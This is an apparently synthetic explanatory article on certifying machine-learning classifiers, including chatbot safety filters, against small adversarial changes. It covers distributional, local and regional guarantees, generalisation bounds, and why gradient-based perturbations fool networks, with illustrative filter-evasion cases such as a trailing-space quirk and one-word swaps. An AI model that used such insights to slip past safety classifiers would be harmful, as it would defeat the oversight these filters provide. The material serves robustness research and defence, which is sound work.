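# Certifying how learned classifiers behave on unseen inputs when small changes can fool them

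## What does it mean to certify a classifier on unseen inputs?

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 after learning of a way around its safeguards. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* raised the possibility that officials wanted models nobody could hack. That would require a guarantee over all inputs, meaning every request anyone could type, in any wording or language, including those nobody has thought of yet.

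Certifying a machine learning model means establishing how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. A *certificate* is a statement about the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs, backed by a proof or a stated level of confidence. Certificates are needed because engineers don't write a neural network's rules themselves. They write a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network does well on a collection of examples, and nobody can simply read those numbers to see how the network works. Such networks classify new inputs well on average, but a change to an input that is too small to notice can change their answer.

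### The classifier and its errors

A *safety classifier* is a learned model that labels an input or output harmful or harmless so that a system can block the harmful ones. One example is a filter that blocks harmful prompts before they reach a chatbot. Its scoring function *f* turns a prompt *x* into a number between 0 and 1, higher for prompts that look more harmful, and the filter blocks *x* when *f*(*x*) reaches a threshold, say 0.5. The resulting decision is *h*(*x*), and the true label *c*(*x*) is the one a careful and well-informed judge would give.

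A *false negative* is a harmful prompt that the filter lets through, and a *false positive* is a harmless one that it blocks. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. With the threshold at 0.3, the filter catches the harmful prompts that scored 0.4, but it also blocks the harmless ones with the same score. Anthropic describes making this trade on purpose in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, and calls this extra coverage a "safety margin".

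The scoring function comes out of a *training sample*, a finite list of prompts with their labels. To conclude anything about prompts outside the list one has to assume something about where prompts come from. The usual assumption is an *input distribution* D, a probability law that produces the prompts in training, in testing and in use, each independently of the others. The *risk* of the classifier is then the probability that it errs on a fresh prompt from D:

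R(*h*) = Pr [ *h*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*) ], with *x* drawn from D.

Accuracy is one minus the risk, and *generalisation* means that performance on fresh prompts is close to performance on the training sample. Because risk is an average over all prompts, it can be low even when a classifier fails on a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a filter that lets everything through has an accuracy of 99.9% and a false negative rate of 100%. For a safety classifier, we therefore want a separate error rate for harmful prompts.

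### Small changes

A *perturbation* is a change to an input, usually with a maximum size ε under a stated measure of distance. For example, a digital image stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A common limit is 8/255 per pixel, which allows every brightness value to move up or down at once by as much as eight of the original steps, about 3% of the range. Another common limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

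The two limits permit quite different changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 8/255 produces a total change of Euclidean length 1.74. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 allows each number to change by only about 2.3/255 if the change is spread evenly, but it also allows a single number to change by half its range. Prompts have no natural measure of distance. One can count altered characters or altered words, or turn the prompt into a list of numbers and measure distance there, and which prompts are close to each other depends on that choice.

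An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, by design, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Robust error* is the probability that the classifier errs on a fresh input or on some permitted perturbation of it:

R_ε(*h*) = Pr [ there is an *x*′ within distance ε of *x* with *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′) ].

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Robust error can never be lower than risk, because leaving the input unchanged is always permitted, but it can be much higher. Suppose ordinary users never end a prompt with a space, and the filter is right on 99.9% of their prompts. Suppose also that training has left the filter with a quirk that reverses its normal answer whenever a prompt ends in exactly two spaces. If the permitted perturbations append at most two spaces, every prompt the filter gets right can be turned into one it gets wrong, because the added spaces don't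 change what the prompt means. The filter was already wrong on the remaining 0.1%, so its robust accuracy is 0% even though its accuracy is 99.9%.

The two figures are consistent because accuracy weights each prompt by how often it occurs, and prompts with two trailing spaces never occur. Robust accuracy depends only on whether a prompt has a misclassified neighbour, however rare that neighbour is. Ordinary testing would barely reveal the quirk even if such prompts did occasionally occur. If one user in ten thousand typed the two spaces by accident, accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 99.89%.

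A third quantity, *error-region robustness*, does not use a fixed ε. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) defines it as the expected distance from a random input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For the filter with the quirk, it is 1.998 spaces, because the distance is two for nearly every prompt and zero for the one in a thousand that the filter already gets wrong.

### Three kinds of guarantee

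Certificates about unseen inputs take three logical forms, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

- Distributional: for a random input from D, with high probability, *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*).
- Local: for every input *x*′ within ε of this particular *x*, *h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*).
- Regional: for every input *x* in region S, *h*(*x*) is acceptable.

A *distributional guarantee* bounds the error rate over inputs from a given distribution. A typical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the filter errs on at most one in a thousand prompts from D. The one in a thousand bounds the probability of an error on the next prompt drawn from D. The 95% is needed because the bound is calculated from a sample, and an unrepresentative sample can yield a false bound. The guarantee doesn't identify which prompts the filter gets wrong. At a million prompts a day, it allows a thousand errors,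 all of which may be variations on one trick. Moreover, an attacker searches for prompts that fool the filter rather than drawing them at random from D.

A *local guarantee* is a proof that the answer does not change for any input within a given distance of one particular input. Testing cannot establish this, because around a single 32-by-32 colour image, the limit of eight steps per number allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, roughly a 1 followed by 3,780 zeros. The simplest proof uses the *Lipschitz constant* L of the scoring function *f*, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′, |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| is at most L times the distance between them. If an image filter has a threshold of 0.5 and an L of 0.6 per unit of Euclidean length, a picture that scores 0.2 is 0.3 below the threshold, so no change shorter than 0.3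 / 0.6 = 0.5 can push its score above the threshold. If L were 300, the guaranteed distance would shrink to 0.001.

The guarantee covers only that one picture, and the next picture needs its own. A system can still certify unseen inputs by computing a certificate for each one when it arrives. This also protects against changes made before the input arrived, because distance is the same in both directions. If an attacker started from *x* and sent *x*′, which is within ε of *x*, a certificate of radius ε around *x*′ also covers *x*, so the altered input gets the same answer as the original would have.

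Researchers summarize local guarantees with *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a local guarantee at the stated perturbation size. If 700 of 1,000 test images meet both conditions at a perturbation size of 8/255, certified accuracy is 70%. Each guarantee covers every input in its image's neighbourhood, but the 70% is an average across the test images. Extending it to images outside the test set again requires a distributional argument.

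A *regional guarantee* is a proof that a property holds for every input in a region described in advance. The region need not surround an input that anyone has seen, and the property can be anything that can be written down. For example, the property could be that a filter blocks every prompt containing a certain string, or that appending a certain sentence never lowers a prompt's score. In these terms, an unhackable safeguard is one with a regional guarantee that it classifies every possible prompt correctly.

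A good distributional guarantee does not imply local ones. The filter with the two-space quirk could pass any statistical test on ordinary prompts, yet it has no local guarantee at a distance of two spaces around any prompt.

### Unchanged and correct

A local guarantee does not imply that a classifier's answer is correct. For example, a filter that lets every prompt through has a constant score, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and it has a valid local guarantee around every prompt at every ε. Each guarantee means only that the answer stays the same within ε of the prompt, even if that answer is wrong.

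The literature is divided over which of the two properties an adversarial example violates. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three definitions in common use. Under "prediction change", an altered input is adversarial if the classifier's answer on it differs from its answer on the original (*h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*)). Under "corrupted instance", the input is adversarial if that answer differs from the true label of the original (*h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*)). Under "error region", it is adversarial if the answer differs from the true label of the altered input itself (*h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′)). A one-word change to a prompt can produce an input that is adversarial under one definition but not another.

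| Original → altered prompt | The filter's behaviour | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I prevent a house fire?" → "How do I start a house fire?" | Lets both through | No | No | Adversarial |
| The same pair | Lets the first through, blocks the second | Adversarial | Adversarial | No |
| A harmful prompt → the same prompt plus a space | Lets both through | No | Adversarial | Adversarial |

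In the second row, the filter does what its owners want, yet it counts as a failure under two of the definitions. The error-region definition matches what people care about, so the formula for robust error above uses it. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* points out that people usually have no labels for the altered inputs and so cannot measure this kind of error directly. The paper uses the corrupted-instance definition instead.

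For images, the difference between the prediction-change and error-region definitions seldom matters. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* notes that they coincide if the classifier was right about the original picture and the altered one looks the same to people, whose judgement supplies the true label. Changing pixels by eight brightness levels rarely turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog. In text, however, swapping one word can turn a safety question into a request for help with arson. A filter certified to give the same answer after any one-word swap would then be guaranteed to misclassify one of the two. If a classifier is correct on an input and its prediction stays the same within distance ε, it is guaranteed to be correct throughout that region only when ε is too small for the true label to change.

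### The specification

A certificate's value therefore depends on its *specification*, the precise statement of which inputs it covers and which outputs are acceptable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove such statements. Each specification in the contest has a pre-condition on the inputs and a post-condition on the outputs. For example, a task might consist of a classifier of handwritten digits, a single image, an ε and a time limit. The contest encodes the task as the description of a counterexample, which here is an input within the permitted range for which the network chooses a different digit. The property holds if a program proves that no input fits this description. If the program finds one that does, the property fails, and anyone can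 check this by running the network on that input.

The program that produces a proof must also be trustworthy. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false statement proved. A sound verifier may still give up, and the contest does not penalise this. It awards ten points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown" or running out of time, but deducts 150 for a wrong verdict. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand, so when two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A false claim of proof can therefore go undetected if no other verifier finds an input that refutes it.

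Even "the network" needs a precise definition. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, and the two can give different results close to a decision boundary. Earlier contests let a counterexample break the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle one program could prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the original constraints exactly. If the output meets them only to within 0.0001, the program still earns its points, but its counterexample cannot be used to show that another program's proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because fixing the software and the platform makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

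These problems are manageable because "a different digit" can be written in symbols, whereas "harmful" can't. If we had an exact formula for harm, we could use it instead of the classifier. Sometimes the text of a request doesn't even settle whether it is harmful. Anthropic puts requests to find security vulnerabilities in an ambiguous class, since a defender might send the same request as an attacker. A proof about a safety classifier must therefore replace harm with a property that can be expressed formally, such as an unchanged answer within ε, or a fixed answer on a region that contains only harmful prompts. In the second case, the proof doesn't cover a paraphrase that falls outside the region, even if the verifier is sound.

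A distributional guarantee does not need the formula, because people can read a sample of prompts and label them one at a time. But it requires that those prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution.

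## Why can a finite sample tell us about unseen inputs?

A list of labelled examples does not logically settle the label of anything outside the list. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and liked none. Four labellings of the other two kinds remain possible. Whatever a learning rule predicts for those two, one labelling makes both predictions right, two make only one prediction right, and one makes both wrong. If the four labellings are equally likely, the rule's expected error on the unseen kinds is one half, the same as guessing.

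The argument works for any number of inputs and any learning rule, including one that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds. Wolpert and Schaffer proved general versions, called the *no-free-lunch theorems*, in the 1990s. Their weak point is the assumption that every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, whatever the seen ones look like. Under this assumption, the seen inputs carry no information about the unseen ones. The tutorial *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that learning is then impossible, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has given a good reason to think the assumption holds.

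A weaker result holds without that assumption. Every rule that turns data into a classifier does badly in some situation where another rule does well. In a standard textbook version, the sample contains at most half of the possible inputs, and for every rule there is a situation in which its expected risk is at least a quarter although another rule would make no errors. So every rule relies on some assumption about the world.

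A finite sample might tell us about unseen inputs because similar inputs usually have the same label, a property called smoothness. Adversarial examples seem to threaten this assumption, so it matters whether generalisation depends on it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, assume instead that the problems worth solving are compressible, meaning that a short program could generate the labels, and construct an algorithm that performs well on all such problems. Their assumption doesn't require smoothness, because a short program can give neighbouring inputs different labels.

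### Counting classifiers

The simplest positive result assumes nothing about labels. Suppose a team fixes a finite set H of candidate filters before it sees any data. Take one of them, *h*, with risk R(*h*). Each training prompt is an independent trial on which *h* errs with probability R(*h*), so its training error R̂(*h*) behaves like the share of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far that share is likely to fall below the true probability:

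Pr [ R(*h*) − R̂(*h*) > *t* ] ≤ exp(−2*nt*²).

This is enough for one filter picked in advance. But a training procedure picks a filter because it did well on the sample, and among many filters the best performer may just have been lucky. The probability that at least one filter in H was lucky by more than *t* is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *t* gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter in H satisfies

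R(*h*) ≤ R̂(*h*) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*) ).

Suppose H contains 2^1000 filters, the sample has 1,000,000 prompts, and δ is 0.05. Then ln|H| is 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. The square root of 696.1 / 2,000,000 is 0.0187, so with 95% confidence, the risk exceeds the training error by at most about 1.9 percentage points, whichever filter the procedure picks. The bound stays small despite the number of filters because it depends on the logarithm of that number, and doubling the number adds only 0.69 to the numerator.

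This bound is consistent with no-free-lunch. If every prompt's label were a coin flip, every filter would have a risk of 50%, and by the same bound, probably no filter in H would have a training error below about 48%. A low training error is therefore evidence that the labels follow a pattern and that H contains a filter close to it. It is not evidence of this if H contains every possible labelling. With N possible prompts there are 2^N labellings, and the square root in the bound falls below 0.5 only when *n* exceeds about 1.4N, which is more training examples than there are prompts. The team has to assume that some filter in a limited set, fixed in advance, fits the labels, and can test that assumption by measuring the training error.

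The derivation does not assume that the classifiers are smooth. For example, each subset of the pixels in a 784-pixel black-and-white image defines a classifier that outputs whether the number of white pixels in the subset is odd. There are 2^784 such classifiers, so with a million examples, the risk of each is within 1.7 percentage points of its training error. Yet changing any one pixel in the subset changes the classifier's output.

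The weights of a neural network are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible networks and ln|H| is useless. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, provides a substitute. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points that don't lie on one line in all eight ways, but they can't separate any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. On *n* inputs, a class of VC dimension *d* can produce at most (e*n*/*d*)^*d* different labellings once *n* is at least *d*, which is far fewer than 2^*n* when *n* is large compared with *d*. Up to constants, the logarithm of this limit, *d* ln(e*n*/*d*), replaces ln|H|.

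*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a class of classifiers supports a guarantee of this kind for every input distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters is a poor substitute for VC dimension, since the curves sin(α*x*) have a single parameter α and an infinite VC dimension. The individual classifiers don't have to be simple, because a small class of only irregular functions gets the same guarantee as a small class of smooth ones.

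### Arguments that rely on distance

Other arguments do assume smoothness. A *nearest-neighbour* classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If inputs with different true labels are always at least a distance *r* apart, the classifier is right about every input that has a training example closer than *r*. If the input space is divided into K cells, each less than *r* across, the classifier can err only on inputs whose cell contains no training example. The expected probability of drawing such an input is at most K/(e*n*). With 1,000 cells and 100,000 examples, this bound is less than 0.4%.

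*Kernel methods* score a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The designer chooses the similarity function, which also defines a distance between inputs and a *norm*, a measure of the scoring function's size. The norm limits how fast the score can change over that distance. After studying such methods, Belkin proposed choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling smoothness a kind of simplicity doesn't explain why the smoothest function should predict well. Whether it does depends on the problem, and they know of no theorem that connects the smoothness of an individual function to generalisation.

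Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, derive a bound from smoothness that applies to many learning algorithms. Before seeing the sample, one divides the space of labelled inputs into K cells. The *loss* is a penalty between 0 and a maximum M, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. An algorithm is robust in their sense, with tolerance τ, if the trained classifier's loss on a training example differs by at most τ from its loss on anything else in the same cell. With probability at least 1 − δ,

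|expected loss − training loss| ≤ τ + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / *n* ).

The tolerance τ covers the difference in loss between a fresh input and a training example in the same cell. The second term covers sampling error, since the share of training examples that land in a cell only approximates the cell's probability. The sum of these discrepancies over all cells is unlikely to exceed the square root, and each unit of discrepancy adds at most M to the gap between training loss and expected loss.

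In one example, every training input is at least a distance γ from the classifier's decision boundary. If the cells are less than γ across, τ is zero. This amounts to a local guarantee around every training example, and the theorem combines these into one distributional guarantee, provided that K is small compared with *n*.

For images, K is very large. Even with a million examples and δ = 0.05, the second term stays below ten percentage points only if there are at most about 7,200 cells. If inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, cells of side 0.1 number 10 in one dimension and 10,000 in four. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so its inputs have 784 dimensions and there are 10^784 cells. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the theorem's bound on the gap between expected and training error is over 10^389, even though no error rate can exceed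 1. Splitting each pixel's range in half instead still leaves about 10^236 cells.

A bound is *vacuous* when it is no better than what we know without any data. This one is vacuous for images because they have many dimensions and the cells are small, and it would be just as vacuous for a classifier with no adversarial examples. Real images occupy only a tiny part of the space. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) uses this kind of structure to get a bound that depends on the training sample and less heavily on K. That helps when many examples share a cell, but two handwritten digits almost never share a cell of side 0.1.

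Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". A classifier that small changes can fool may still meet this condition, because weak robustness requires only that the average loss on most fresh samples be no higher than the training loss, in the limit of large samples. It places no condition on the neighbours of any particular input. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model may generalise well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust in the original, stronger sense.

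### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment showed that the capacity bounds also fail for large networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again without retuning. One network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

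A VC bound depends on the class of networks, the sample size and δ, but not on the labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points, so any such valid bound for these networks and this sample size must be at least that large. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap was only about 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labelling of *n* inputs in *d* dimensions. For CIFAR10 that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the experiment's network.

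The same training procedure also reached networks that fit random labels, so it is not confined to a small, well-behaved part of the class. Generalisation doesn't depend on the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting either. Test accuracy was 89.05% with random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, and only about three points lower without them.

This is consistent with the theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds under every distribution, and that a network can do well on a particular distribution without such a guarantee. But an informative bound for large networks has to depend on which network the training procedure produced.

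### Bounds from short descriptions

The derivation for a finite class gave every classifier an equal share of the failure probability δ. The shares can also be unequal. Before seeing the data, one chooses a *prior* P, a set of weights that add up to at most 1, and allots *h* the share δP(*h*). The same steps then give

R(*h*) ≤ R̂(*h*) + √( (ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*) ).

If P(*h*) is 1/|H| for every classifier, this is the earlier bound. A *compression bound* sets P(*h*) to 2^−*b* for a classifier that takes *b* bits to write down in a code fixed beforehand, which makes ln(1/P(*h*)) equal to 0.69*b*. A filter with a 1,000-bit description has the same margin of 1.9 percentage points as before, even if the code can also describe networks with billions of parameters. A network that has fitted random labels does not get a small margin this way, because its description must contain the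 information in those labels.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this from one classifier to a probability distribution Q over classifiers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from the prior P, replaces ln(1/P(*h*)). It is smaller when Q spreads over a wide region, so a bound can be tight if many settings of the weights near the trained ones work about equally well.

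Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a PAC-Bayes bound to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Then they added random noise to the weights and adjusted the amount for each weight to make the bound as small as possible. The resulting bounds on the error rate were 16% to 22%. On held-out test images, the noisy networks had an error rate of about 3%, so the test set gave a much tighter estimate than the bounds did. Upper estimates of the VC dimension ran from 26 million to 187 million, far too large to give a useful bound from 55,000 images. For a network trained on random labels, the PAC-Bayes bound was vacuous, as it should be.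 It can therefore distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones, which a VC bound has to treat alike, although it applies to the noisy network rather than the original one.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained the first such guarantees for realistic networks on ImageNet by compressing them. They also found that the more a network overfits, the more bits it takes to describe. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered the bound on the error rate from 46% to 11.55% for MNIST, with a network compressed to 0.38 kilobytes, and from 96.5% to 94.1% for ImageNet. Guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 categories gives an error rate of 99.9%, so a bound of 94.1% is not vacuous, but it would be of no use to anyone relying on the classifier.

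For language models, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as an independent example, since the words in a document depend on each other. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that bounds that treat whole documents as the examples need more than a hundredfold compression, which severely degrades the model. The paper instead uses *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In a typical case calculated in the paper, the training loss is about 2 and the bound allows the expected loss to be 1.8 higher, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. The model therefore gives the right token a probability of about 14% in training (as a geometric average), and the bound guarantees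 only about 2%. This guarantee covers only fresh next tokens in the contexts of the training data, not fresh documents.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss on unseen inputs by counting the internal features the model uses, rather than counting its parameters. For the language model Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. For the smaller GPT-2, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, but it is no better than random guessing when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000.

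A team can also build a classifier by writing a prompt for an existing language model. The class then consists of all possible prompts, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that a vocabulary V gives |V|^L prompts of length L. With 50,000 tokens and a length of 20, the natural logarithm of that number is only 216. The finite-class formula then gives a margin of 10.5 percentage points for 10,000 labelled examples, but 105 points for 100 examples, which guarantees nothing. For small samples, the paper proposes a more informative prior, which gives more weight to prompts that are likely to work.

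The strongest results for language models so far concern *fine-tuning*, in which developers train an existing model further for a particular task. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They only had to describe the change to the model, so they trained a large update and then trained a heavily compressed one to imitate it. With 95% confidence, they can guarantee an accuracy 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the model before fine-tuning. The compressed update kept 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy. The samples were large, ranging from about 439,000 to 2.5 million problems.

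Zhu and colleagues state that the guarantee fails if the problems encountered in use come from a different distribution than the sample. It also requires that the original model was not trained on the sampled problems, because that model has to be independent of the sample. Such training is hard to rule out for problem sets that anyone can download.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that compression bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible, and that this is itself an assumption about the problem. The assumption affects how small the bound is, but not whether it is valid. If no short description fits the data, the bound is large and the team can see that it has no useful guarantee.

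All the arguments in the table need training examples and fresh inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution.

| Argument | What else it needs | Assumes smoothness in the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite class | A limited set of classifiers, fixed in advance | No |
| VC dimension | A class that cannot fit every labelling of a large sample | No |
| PAC-Bayes and compression | A prior fixed in advance; for a tight bound, a short description or a wide region of good weights | No |
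| Nearest neighbour | Differently labelled inputs that lie apart, and training examples close to most inputs | Yes |
| Kernel methods | A scoring function of small norm that fits the labels | Yes, in the distance that the kernel defines |
| Xu and Mannor's bound | Similar loss throughout each cell, and far fewer cells than examples | Yes, when the cells group nearby inputs |

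## Why do tiny changes flip a network's answer?

Adversarial examples in deep networks came to light when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choice. They took an image *x* and a wrong label *t*, and looked for the shortest perturbation *r* for which the network labels *x* + *r* as *t*. Finding the shortest one exactly is too hard, so they minimised a sum instead:

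*c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *t*).

The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to the answer *t*, and the number *c* sets how much a longer perturbation adds to the sum. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, finds a low value of this sum using the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel changes.

The search worked on every network tested, including small classifiers of MNIST digits, AlexNet (the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest) and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. For AlexNet, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. For MNIST it was about 0.06, and the digits were still easy to read, but the network misclassified all of them. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible, yet the network still classified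 about half of them correctly.

The perturbations also *transferred*, meaning that they fooled networks other than the one used to find them. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Each network's error rate was 5.9% on adversarial examples made for the other, compared with 2.4% on images with random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 43% and 2.7%. An explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to cover why small designed changes succeed where much larger random ones fail, and why they often work on a network the attacker never used.

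### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that tiny changes flip a network's answer because the network is too linear, whereas early explanations had blamed overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker moves every input number by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds ε times the size of the weight to the score. With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the score rises by ε*mn*.

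A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has *n* = 150,528 input numbers. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each input changes by one brightness step, 1/255, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 5.9. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, that is enough to move the probability from 5% to 95%. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total then grows with √*n* rather than *n*, so the score moves by only about 0.015, and a probability of 5% becomes at most about 5.1%.

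Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether this makes them vulnerable in the same way as linear models. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it raised a deep network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A quarter of the brightness range is not a tiny change, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. The method also fooled a plain linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That classifier is neither deep nor very flexible, so the early explanations can't account for its failure.

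The linear account also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact endpoint, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and another network with similar weights will get many of the same inputs wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights because they all generalise. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. Where both were wrong, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A classifier based on closeness to stored templates, which is far from linear, agreed with the deep network only 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain all the errors that transfer.

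A linear classifier can have many inputs and still be robust, because the evidence in a natural image can add up across pixels, just as small changes can. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the task of telling all-white images from all-black ones, with pixel values near +1 or −1. A classifier that adds up all the pixels withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of them, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network that fits opposite labels on nearly identical images must change its output steeply between them. Stopping after one pass through the training data produced a robust network, so the fragility in this case came from fitting the wrong labels.

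The linear account provably applies to networks with random weights. When a linear function has random weights, the positive and negative contributions to its score mostly cancel, so the score is small compared with the change an aligned perturbation could produce. For an input *x* with *n* numbers, flipping the score's sign typically takes a perturbation about 1/√*n* of the length of *x*, which is 0.26% when *n* is 150,528. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved a similar result for deep networks whose units output the larger of zero and their input, provided the number of layers is fixed and no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. Under these conditions, for any given input, the network's gradient barely changes over a fairly large ball around that input. With high probability over the choice of weights,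 a step along the gradient of at most *C*/√*n* times the input's length flips the sign of the output, where *C* is a constant that grows with the number of layers.

The theorem fails for very deep random networks, since their output hardly depends on the input. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extend this work to convolutional networks, a standard design for images. But Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to work. Random networks also can't explain transfer, because two of them have unrelated gradients, so a perturbation designed for one is little better than noise for the other.

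Some recent work looks for the same kind of adding up inside trained networks. An internal layer represents each pattern it detects, called a *feature*, as a direction. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some features overlap. This is called *superposition*. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18, a common image network, computes its scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from only 512 dimensions. Natural images activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. If twenty features each overlap by 0.05 with the feature for "cat", activating all twenty at full strength raises the "cat" reading as much as a real cat would.

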